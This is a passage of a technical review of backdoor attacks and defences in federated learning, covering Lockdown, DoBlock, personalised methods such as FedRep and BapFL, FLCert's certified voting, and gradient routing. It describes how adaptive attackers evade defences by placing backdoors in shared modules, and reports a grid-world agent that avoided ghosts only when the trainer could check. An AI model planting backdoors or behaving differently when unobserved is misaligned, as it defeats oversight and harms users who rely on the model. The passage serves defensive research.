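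Fenaux and colleagues attribute the failures to how far an attack's updates deviate from the honest ones. Filters and clipping handle large deviations, while removal methods such as fine-tuning handle small ones because they can erase a weak backdoor without ruining the model. An attacker can therefore choose a deviation of whatever size a single defence misses. To prevent this, they combine both kinds of defence. After filtering, the server fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean images, about 4% of the training data, and clips the gradients to keep the fine-tuning stable.

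Fenaux and colleagues tested FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics, each combined with fine-tuning, against up to eight malicious clients out of twenty. With eight, ASR was 13.7%, 26.9% and 35.5% respectively, and benign accuracy was between 74.9% and 79.6%. They call all three combinations undefeated, but they seem to count a defence as broken only when ASR passes 50%. An attack that works on more than a third of triggered images would be a serious problem in most applications. Norm clipping with fine-tuning failed against four malicious clients, with an ASR of 67.9%.

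The attacks on the combinations may also have been too weak. Fenaux and colleagues reused their attacks on the filters because they reasoned that an optimal attack on a filter must also be optimal against the filter plus fine-tuning. This follows if only the size of the deviation matters. But two updates of the same size can differ in how well they survive further training, which is why Neurotoxin works against FedAvg. Lockdown gives another reason to doubt that only size matters, because FixMask and an ordinary BadNet attack can change slightly different parameters by similar amounts and get completely different results against it.

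Still, fine-tuning might be a useful addition to Lockdown because it acts on the surviving parameters, where fusion has no effect. FixMask attackers send updates of ordinary size, and Fenaux and colleagues found that their fine-tuning could remove a simple BadNet backdoor planted by one client in twenty. However, the server would need some trustworthy clean images, which Lockdown was designed to do without.

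### What a convincing test would include

Huang and colleagues deserve credit for designing attacks on their own defence and publishing the failures, since many researchers don't consider such attacks. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them outside federated learning, and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

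The most informative next test of Lockdown would use an attacker that chooses its mask on clean images and trains on poisoned ones. The attacker needs to control only its own client's software, which is the usual assumption in this field, and the attack targets both the default and the repaired version. If Lockdown stopped this attack at a swap rate of 0.1, the case for it would be much stronger. Testing the Omniscience attack at the same rate would then give an idea of the worst case, and testing separate masks without faster swapping would show whether the second repair has any effect.

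Lian and colleagues found that an attack can appear weak because it is poorly tuned. On Fashion-MNIST, splitting a trigger among attackers seemed to lower ASR by 53.8 points compared with giving each attacker the whole trigger. After longer training for both attacks, the split version's ASR was 0.8 points higher. A researcher testing Lockdown should therefore vary the attackers' learning rate, local training time, share of poisoned data and scaling, and report the most successful combination. The attackers should also know the fusion threshold and be able to collude.

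ASR alone doesn't show why an attack failed. Lian and colleagues recommend also reporting how many malicious updates a defence lets through. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Multi-Krum accepted 5.2% of them. Another filter, FLTrust, accepted 63.5% but still cut ASR to 20.6%. The equivalent measure for Lockdown would be the share of the attackers' parameters that survives fusion. If an attack fails even though most of those parameters survive, the defence may depend on the attacker's mistakes, and a better attack might succeed.

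Tests should also include simple attacks, because a defence that handles difficult attacks can still fail against easy ones. Abad and colleagues recommend testing simple, worst-case and adaptive attacks together, and cite a method under which the basic BadNets attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8%. Any setting proposed as a repair for Lockdown should be put through the original tests again, on several datasets and with several random seeds, so that its protection against FixMask and its accuracy on clean images are measured on the same version of the defence.

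## Other ways to limit where a client can write

Lockdown lets each client choose its own mask, and attackers can exploit that choice. Other designs set the limits on writing without input from clients. A designer can keep part of every client's model private, a server can train separate models on separate groups of clients and combine the models' predictions by vote, or a trainer who can see all the data can decide which parameters each example may change.

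| Design | Who sets the boundary | What a malicious client can still affect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Each client, at a density the server sets | Any parameter in its mask | Accuracy when clients' data differ |
| Private parts | The designer | The shared part of everyone's model | No single model that works for everyone |
| Voting groups | The server | Its own group's vote | Less training data per model, and many models to run |
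| Gradient routing | A trainer who sees the data | Nothing, because the trainer runs everything | Some general performance, and the privacy of the data |

### Sharing only a module for image style

Tan and colleagues proposed DoBlock, a defence for clients whose images come from different domains, meaning sources with their own style, such as sketches or photographs. Each client has its own classifier, which never leaves the device. Clients share only a small network called the *domain infuser*, which adjusts an image's style before the classifier receives it.

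The design follows from an experiment with FedAvg on the Digits collection. ASR was 1.4% when attackers added a trigger to their images but kept the true labels, 10.2% when they changed the labels without adding a trigger, and 99.4% when they did both. A backdoor therefore needs a learned link between trigger and label. Tan and colleagues reasoned that attackers can't pass this link on if clients never share the part of the model that assigns labels.

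The infuser first passes an image $x$ through a convolutional layer. From the result, a small domain classifier estimates which domain the image comes from, and an embedding layer turns that estimate into a set of maps, $z$. A second convolutional layer refines the output of the first into features $h(x)$. The last step, feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), scales and shifts these features by amounts that depend on the estimated domain:

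$$\tilde{x} = \gamma_z \odot h(x) + \beta_z$$

The infuser computes $\gamma_z$ and $\beta_z$ from $z$. Its output $\tilde{x}$ has the same dimensions as the original image, so the client's classifier can take either one as input.

Each round has two training phases. The client first freezes its classifier and trains the infuser to reduce

$$L = \text{CE}(f(\tilde{x}; w), y) + \alpha\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, k)$$

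The first term is the error of the classifier $f$, with parameters $w$, when it predicts the label $y$ from the adjusted image. The second measures how far the domain estimate $q$ is from the client's actual domain $k$. The client then freezes the infuser and trains the classifier on the original images, adding the adjusted ones about half the time. It sends only the infuser to the server, which averages the clients' infusers as FedAvg averages whole models. After training, each client uses the shared infuser followed by its own classifier.

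With eight of twenty clients malicious, DoBlock's ASR was 0.7% on Digits and 2.2% on PACS. Under FedAvg with no attack, it was 0.9% and 2.7%, so these attacks left no measurable backdoor in honest clients' models. DoBlock's ASR stayed below 2.5% across eight kinds of attack, including a test in which only one client per domain was honest. Lockdown and most filters would work poorly in that test because they need honest clients to outnumber or outweigh the attackers. DoBlock doesn't need this because it doesn't count votes or compare updates.

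With no attackers, DoBlock was also more accurate than FedAvg, at 90.2% against 82.1% on Digits and 92.3% against 86.4% on PACS. This isn't quite a fair comparison, because a private classifier can specialise in its own client's images, while FedAvg's single model has to handle every style. A comparison with clients that share nothing would be more useful. Such clients would be completely safe from one another's backdoors, so DoBlock is worth using only if the infuser makes clients more accurate than they would be alone. Tan and colleagues' main comparisons don't include this baseline.

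Tan and colleagues' ablation suggests that the style adjustment contributes fairly little. Removing the domain classifier and FiLM lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on Digits and 1.7 on PACS, and ASR was still only 1.5% and 2.4%. The protection therefore comes mainly from keeping the classifiers private, as they acknowledge. Accuracy also fell when they divided the same data among more clients, as one would expect if each client depends heavily on its own images.

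### Whether the shared module can carry a backdoor

Tan and colleagues argue that the infuser is too simple, and too focused on style, to learn an association between a trigger and a label. They offer no proof, and two features of the design give reason for doubt. The first training phase uses labels, so a malicious client's false labels affect the infuser. Every honest client then applies the averaged infuser to every image it classifies. The infuser could do harm without assigning any labels itself, by making triggered images look enough like the target class that honest clients' classifiers give them the target label.

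Style is also hard to separate from content. *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration* (2026), which is about accuracy, not attacks, points out that features specific to one domain also contain information about the class. For example, the strokes of a sketch also form the outline of the object. A module that can change style can therefore probably change content too.

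DoBlock's low ASR is weak evidence on this question, because attackers in the tests had little reason to put the backdoor in the infuser. An attacker that follows the two-phase routine also trains its private classifier on poisoned images. Once that classifier recognises the trigger, the error on poisoned images is small, so the infuser learns little from them. Most of the backdoor then stays in the classifier, which nobody else receives. Attackers that follow Lockdown's rules seem to fail in a similar way, because they rely on parameters that fusion deletes.

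The eight attacks include scaled updates and Neurotoxin, but Tan and colleagues designed none of them to target the infuser. Tan and colleagues also assume that attackers manipulate their local training but otherwise follow the protocol. A convincing test would use attackers that know how DoBlock works and try to put the backdoor in the infuser. Repeating that test with infusers of different sizes would show whether simplicity protects them.

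### Private classifiers in personalised federated learning

Similar designs have already faced attackers of this kind. *Personalised federated learning* gives each client a model suited to its own data. Many of its methods split the network into a *feature extractor*, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing it, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. Clients share the extractor, and each client keeps its own classifier.

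Qin, Yao and colleagues ran 600 experiments on six personalised methods in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023). The most effective attack blended a faint picture into the whole image and reached 97.5% ASR with FedAvg and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. FedRep, which keeps the classifier private, held that attack below 20% and the other three attacks below 10%. Methods that shared the whole model gave little or no lasting protection, even when each client then adapted the model to its own data. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024), by contrast, reports that existing attacks failed against both full and partial sharing on Fashion-MNIST, although it also develops an attack that works.

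Qin and colleagues also plotted the output of FedRep's shared extractor. Most triggered images fell into a single cluster, so the extractor had learned to detect the trigger. But honest clients' classifiers, which aren't shared, hadn't learned to give that cluster the attacker's label.

In *FL-PLAS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached the stronger conclusion that the backdoor depends on the classifier alone. They swapped extractors and classifiers between a clean and a backdoored network trained on handwritten digits. With the backdoored classifier, ASR was 100% whichever extractor they used. With the clean classifier, it was 10%, about what one would expect if a tenth of the test images already belonged to the target class.

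That conclusion probably doesn't apply to all networks. The network had only four layers, and the "classifier" was two of them, so much of the trigger recognition could happen there. The two networks probably also shared a random starting point, because the hybrids classified at least 98% of clean images correctly, and networks trained from different starting points normally produce incompatible features. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but another of their tests shows that the position of the boundary matters. With 90% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, sharing the first 11 layers of a MobileNet gave an ASR of 10.9%. Sharing one more layer raised it to 36.9% and improved accuracy by only 0.4 points.

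Qin and colleagues have more direct evidence that an extractor can carry a backdoor. They took models trained with FedAvg, replaced each client's classifier with a randomly initialized one, and trained it on that client's clean data. This cut BadNet's ASR from 76.5% to 6.4% on a small network, but only from 89.2% to 39.3% on ResNet-18, where the blended attack still reached 47.2%. Since the new classifiers were trained only on clean images, the remaining effect must come from an extractor that makes triggered images resemble the target class, which is what an attacker would want DoBlock's infuser to do.

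Unlike voting and filtering, private classifiers can work when most clients are malicious. With 90% of clients malicious, FL-PLAS kept ASR for a fixed trigger at 5% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76%, compared with 79% for FedAvg without an attack. But the attack was surprisingly weak. With no defence, it succeeded only 35% of the time on CIFAR-10, about half the rate that four attackers among forty achieved in Lockdown's tests. An edge-case attack, which used unusual photographs of planes instead of an added trigger, still succeeded 47% of the time against FL-PLAS.

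### When attackers target the shared part

Qin and colleagues tested a single attacker that could only poison data and took part in every tenth round. In *BapFL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave attackers control of their own training. These attackers aimed the poisoning at the shared extractor and kept their private classifiers clean. ASR on honest clients' personalised models reached 94.2% on handwritten digits, 80.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. Of six additional defences, only Multi-Krum was effective, and a modified attack reached an ASR of 70.6% against it.

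This seriously weakens the claim that private classifiers block backdoors. They protected clients well against ordinary poisoning because the attacker's classifier learned the trigger and stayed on the attacker's device. Once the attacker prevented its classifier from learning the trigger, the backdoor moved into the shared part. Ye and colleagues didn't attack DoBlock, and the attack might work less well there because DoBlock's infuser is much smaller than a feature extractor. But an attacker could apply the same idea to DoBlock without any information about other clients.

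Keeping less of the model private gives even weaker protection. FedBN keeps only the batch-normalisation layers private. Qin and colleagues found that it held ASR below 20% on ResNet-18 with non-IID data but gave no protection with IID data, when clients' private layers were more alike. Ye and colleagues found its protection negligible. In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) tested it on non-IID data with ten malicious clients among a hundred, and even plain BadNet reached 94.9% ASR on CIFAR-10. The number of attackers is one likely reason the results differ, although the networks and the share of training the attackers controlled also differed.

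Since the extractor can carry a backdoor, a defence needs some way to protect it. *FeatShield* (2025), which shares five authors with DoBlock, aims to isolate malicious feature extractors. DoBlock avoids sharing extractors, but clients lose the benefit of training one together. That may be acceptable for a hospital with thousands of scans, but a phone with a few dozen labelled photographs probably couldn't train a good classifier alone.

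### Separate models that vote

A server can avoid the problem of a shared part by training several models that have no clients in common. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into $N$ groups and trains one model per group, using FedAvg or any other federated method. To classify an image, the server runs all $N$ models and chooses the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, it chooses the one that comes first in a fixed order.

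The server assigns clients to groups by hashing their user IDs, so a client can't choose or change its group. Within its group, a malicious client can do anything, including replacing the group's whole model. Unlike Lockdown's vote on parameters, FLCert's vote is on the final labels, so it doesn't matter where in a group's model the backdoor is.

This design comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that without malicious clients, $n_y$ models vote for label $y$, which wins, and $n_z$ vote for the runner-up $z$. Now let $m$ clients become malicious. Each belongs to one group, so they can corrupt at most $m$ models. In the worst case, every corrupted model had voted for $y$ and switches to $z$, which gives

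$$n'_y \ge n_y - m, \qquad n'_z \le n_z + m$$

Each switch costs $y$ one vote and gives $z$ one, so the margin shrinks by two:

$$n'_y - n'_z \ge n_y - n_z - 2m$$

The prediction therefore stays the same whenever $n_y - n_z > 2m$. If the margin is exactly $2m$, the worst case is a tie, and the prediction stays the same only if $y$ comes before $z$ in the fixed order. No other label can win, because none started with more votes than $z$.

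For example, suppose 20 models classify a photograph of a plane, with 13 votes for "plane", 4 for "horse" and 3 for other classes. The margin is 9, so the prediction can withstand four malicious clients, who could at most change the vote to 9 against 8. Five could change it to 8 against 9, and "horse" would win. The attackers might change fewer votes if some of them are in the same group, but they can't change more.

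The argument holds for any method of attack, including scaled updates, collusion and attacks made with full knowledge of the defence. It requires the unaffected groups to produce exactly the same models as before, so Cao and colleagues fix all the random seeds. It also requires a limit on the number of malicious clients. An attacker who can register hundreds of fake phones can join hundreds of groups, so the guarantee depends on how well the server controls registration.

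The guarantee also doesn't cover triggers that fool honestly trained models, as some optimised patterns may. It ensures only that malicious clients can't change the label the vote gives to a particular image, and with such a trigger the honest groups may vote for the wrong label without any poisoning. Small fixed triggers rarely have this effect, and Cao and colleagues found similar guaranteed accuracy for images with and without them.

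### What the guarantee costs

Cao and colleagues measure *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the vote provably classifies correctly whatever a given number of malicious clients do. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups and 100 clients malicious, certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 81% when they distributed the examples evenly. With a less even split, it was at most 74%. An ordinary FedAvg model has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client, because that client could replace the model.

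These are lower bounds, so accuracy under a real attack could be higher. By contrast, Lockdown's published accuracy figures apply only to the attacks that researchers tested.

But digits are easy to learn from little data. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, the average group has only two clients, and random hashing would leave about 68 groups empty. More groups make the vote harder to overturn but give each model less data, so accuracy without an attack falls. On harder tasks, Cao and colleagues used far fewer groups. For CIFAR-10, they divided 100 clients into 20 groups, where even a unanimous vote can withstand at most ten malicious clients.

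The formula would require a large margin in Lockdown's main test. With forty clients in 20 groups of two, four attackers could shift the margin by eight votes. If all the dissenting models chose the same wrong label, the correct one would need at least 15 of the 20 votes, and each model would have trained on only about 2,500 images. With eight malicious clients among twenty, as in DoBlock's tests, the margin would have to exceed 16 votes even if every client had its own group. FLCert is therefore best suited to large federations in which attackers are a small minority.

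Cao and colleagues also tested groups that overlap, each made up of $k$ clients drawn at random from all $n$. A group is safe if it contains none of the $m$ malicious clients, so the winning label's lead, as a share of all possible groups, has to exceed

$$2\left(1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right)$$

With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and groups of two, the required lead is 38% for overlapping groups and 40% (200 votes out of 500) for separate ones. This may explain why overlapping groups did slightly better against many attackers. But there are usually too many possible groups to train them all. Choosing 10 clients from 100 gives about 17 trillion, so the server has to estimate the vote from a sample. With the small samples used for CIFAR-10, the estimate was too imprecise to guarantee anything against even one malicious client. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) presented an earlier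 version of the method in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. It also used random groups and reached 88% certified accuracy on digits with 20 malicious clients among 1,000.

Clients don't have to do more work than in ordinary federated learning. With separate groups, each client helps train only one model, and a small group's model needs fewer rounds. When Cao and colleagues kept each client's work the same as in ordinary federated learning, certified accuracy on the uneven digits was 73%, compared with a maximum of 74%.

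The finished model is demanding to use because every prediction requires running all $N$ models. Five hundred copies of Lockdown's ResNet-9 would take up about 13 GB at four bytes per parameter. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel, which is realistic for a data centre. It would be much harder on a phone, and phones are the main reason for having so many clients.

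### Masks set by a trusted trainer

Masks are much more reliable when the person who sets them can see the data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for a single trainer to confine a skill or body of knowledge to one region of a network, usually to delete it later. The trainer assigns a mask to each example, or even each word, rather than to each client.

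If $a$ is the output of a layer and $m$ is the mask for the current example, the network uses

$$\tilde{a} = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{sg}(a)$$

The stop-gradient operation, sg, leaves a value unchanged but blocks gradients from passing back through it. The two terms always add up to $a$, so, unlike in Lockdown, the whole network takes part in the prediction. Only the region that the mask selects learns from the example.

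Cloud and colleagues remove unwanted knowledge in three steps, which they call *Expand, Route, Ablate*. They add extra neurons to some layers, then train the model while directing what it learns from the unwanted data towards those neurons. Finally, they delete the added neurons and briefly train the model on other data to repair the damage.

The first test of this method used a small language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. It aimed to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. With only some of these stories labelled, the method removed more of the ability than retraining from scratch without the labelled ones. However, it made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. With all the forest stories labelled, leaving them out of training best resisted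 later attempts to restore the ability.

Routing can do better than leaving the data out when some of the forest stories are unlabelled. If a trainer removes only the labelled stories, the model still learns about forests from the unlabelled ones. With routing, the extra neurons learn from the labelled stories and then help to predict the unlabelled ones too. This lowers the error on the unlabelled stories, so training on them does less to teach the rest of the network about forests. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. A similar process might explain why an obedient attacker's few extra parameters matter so much in Lockdown.

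Cloud and colleagues then tested a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "antibodies", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair it. Finally, they tried to restore the lost knowledge by training the model on two documents about hazardous biology. The table shows the change in *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

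| Test text | Immediately after deletion | After repair and attempted restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 fragments | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

At first, the deletion hurt the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on biology. After the repair, the model recovered almost completely on ordinary text but less well on biology. The second row shows that the effect extended beyond the 20 chosen fragments, which supports absorption. But the lasting effect was modest. An increase of 0.18 in loss means the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, rose by about 20%, compared with 3% for ordinary text. Loss on documents also doesn't show whether the model could still help someone with dangerous work. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on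 which data the trainer routes, where they go and how strong the masks are.

The method also worked in a simple game, where an agent learned to move around a grid with two kinds of target, a diamond it was supposed to reach and a ghost it was supposed to avoid. The trainer could see which target the agent had reached in only some of the games. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when the trainer could check and sought them out when the trainer couldn't. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the two behaviours to separate modules and used only the diamond module after training. When the trainer could check 5% of targets, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight.

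### Why a federated server can't simply do the same

Gradient routing and Lockdown both use masks to control which parameters training can change, and both delete parameters at the end. In gradient routing, the trainer decides in advance where the unwanted material will go, and so knows which parameters to delete. Lockdown's server has to infer which ones to delete from the masks that clients report, and a malicious client can report any mask.

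A trusted trainer can set the masks because it sees the data and runs the training program, but a federated server does neither. The server can't route poisoned images to a separate region without knowing which images are poisoned, and attackers won't label them. Absorption reduces the number of labels a trainer needs, but the trainer still needs some labeled examples to start with. Absorption might therefore help a company that trains a model centrally and has already identified some of the poisoned data.

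A federated server knows which client sent each update, so it could route updates by client instead. It could give each client a few parameters of its own and delete them if that client later proved to be malicious. Deleting them would remove the backdoor only if the attacker had put it there, and an attacker would have good reason to put it in the parameters that all clients share. If the server allowed no shared parameters, clients couldn't learn from one another.
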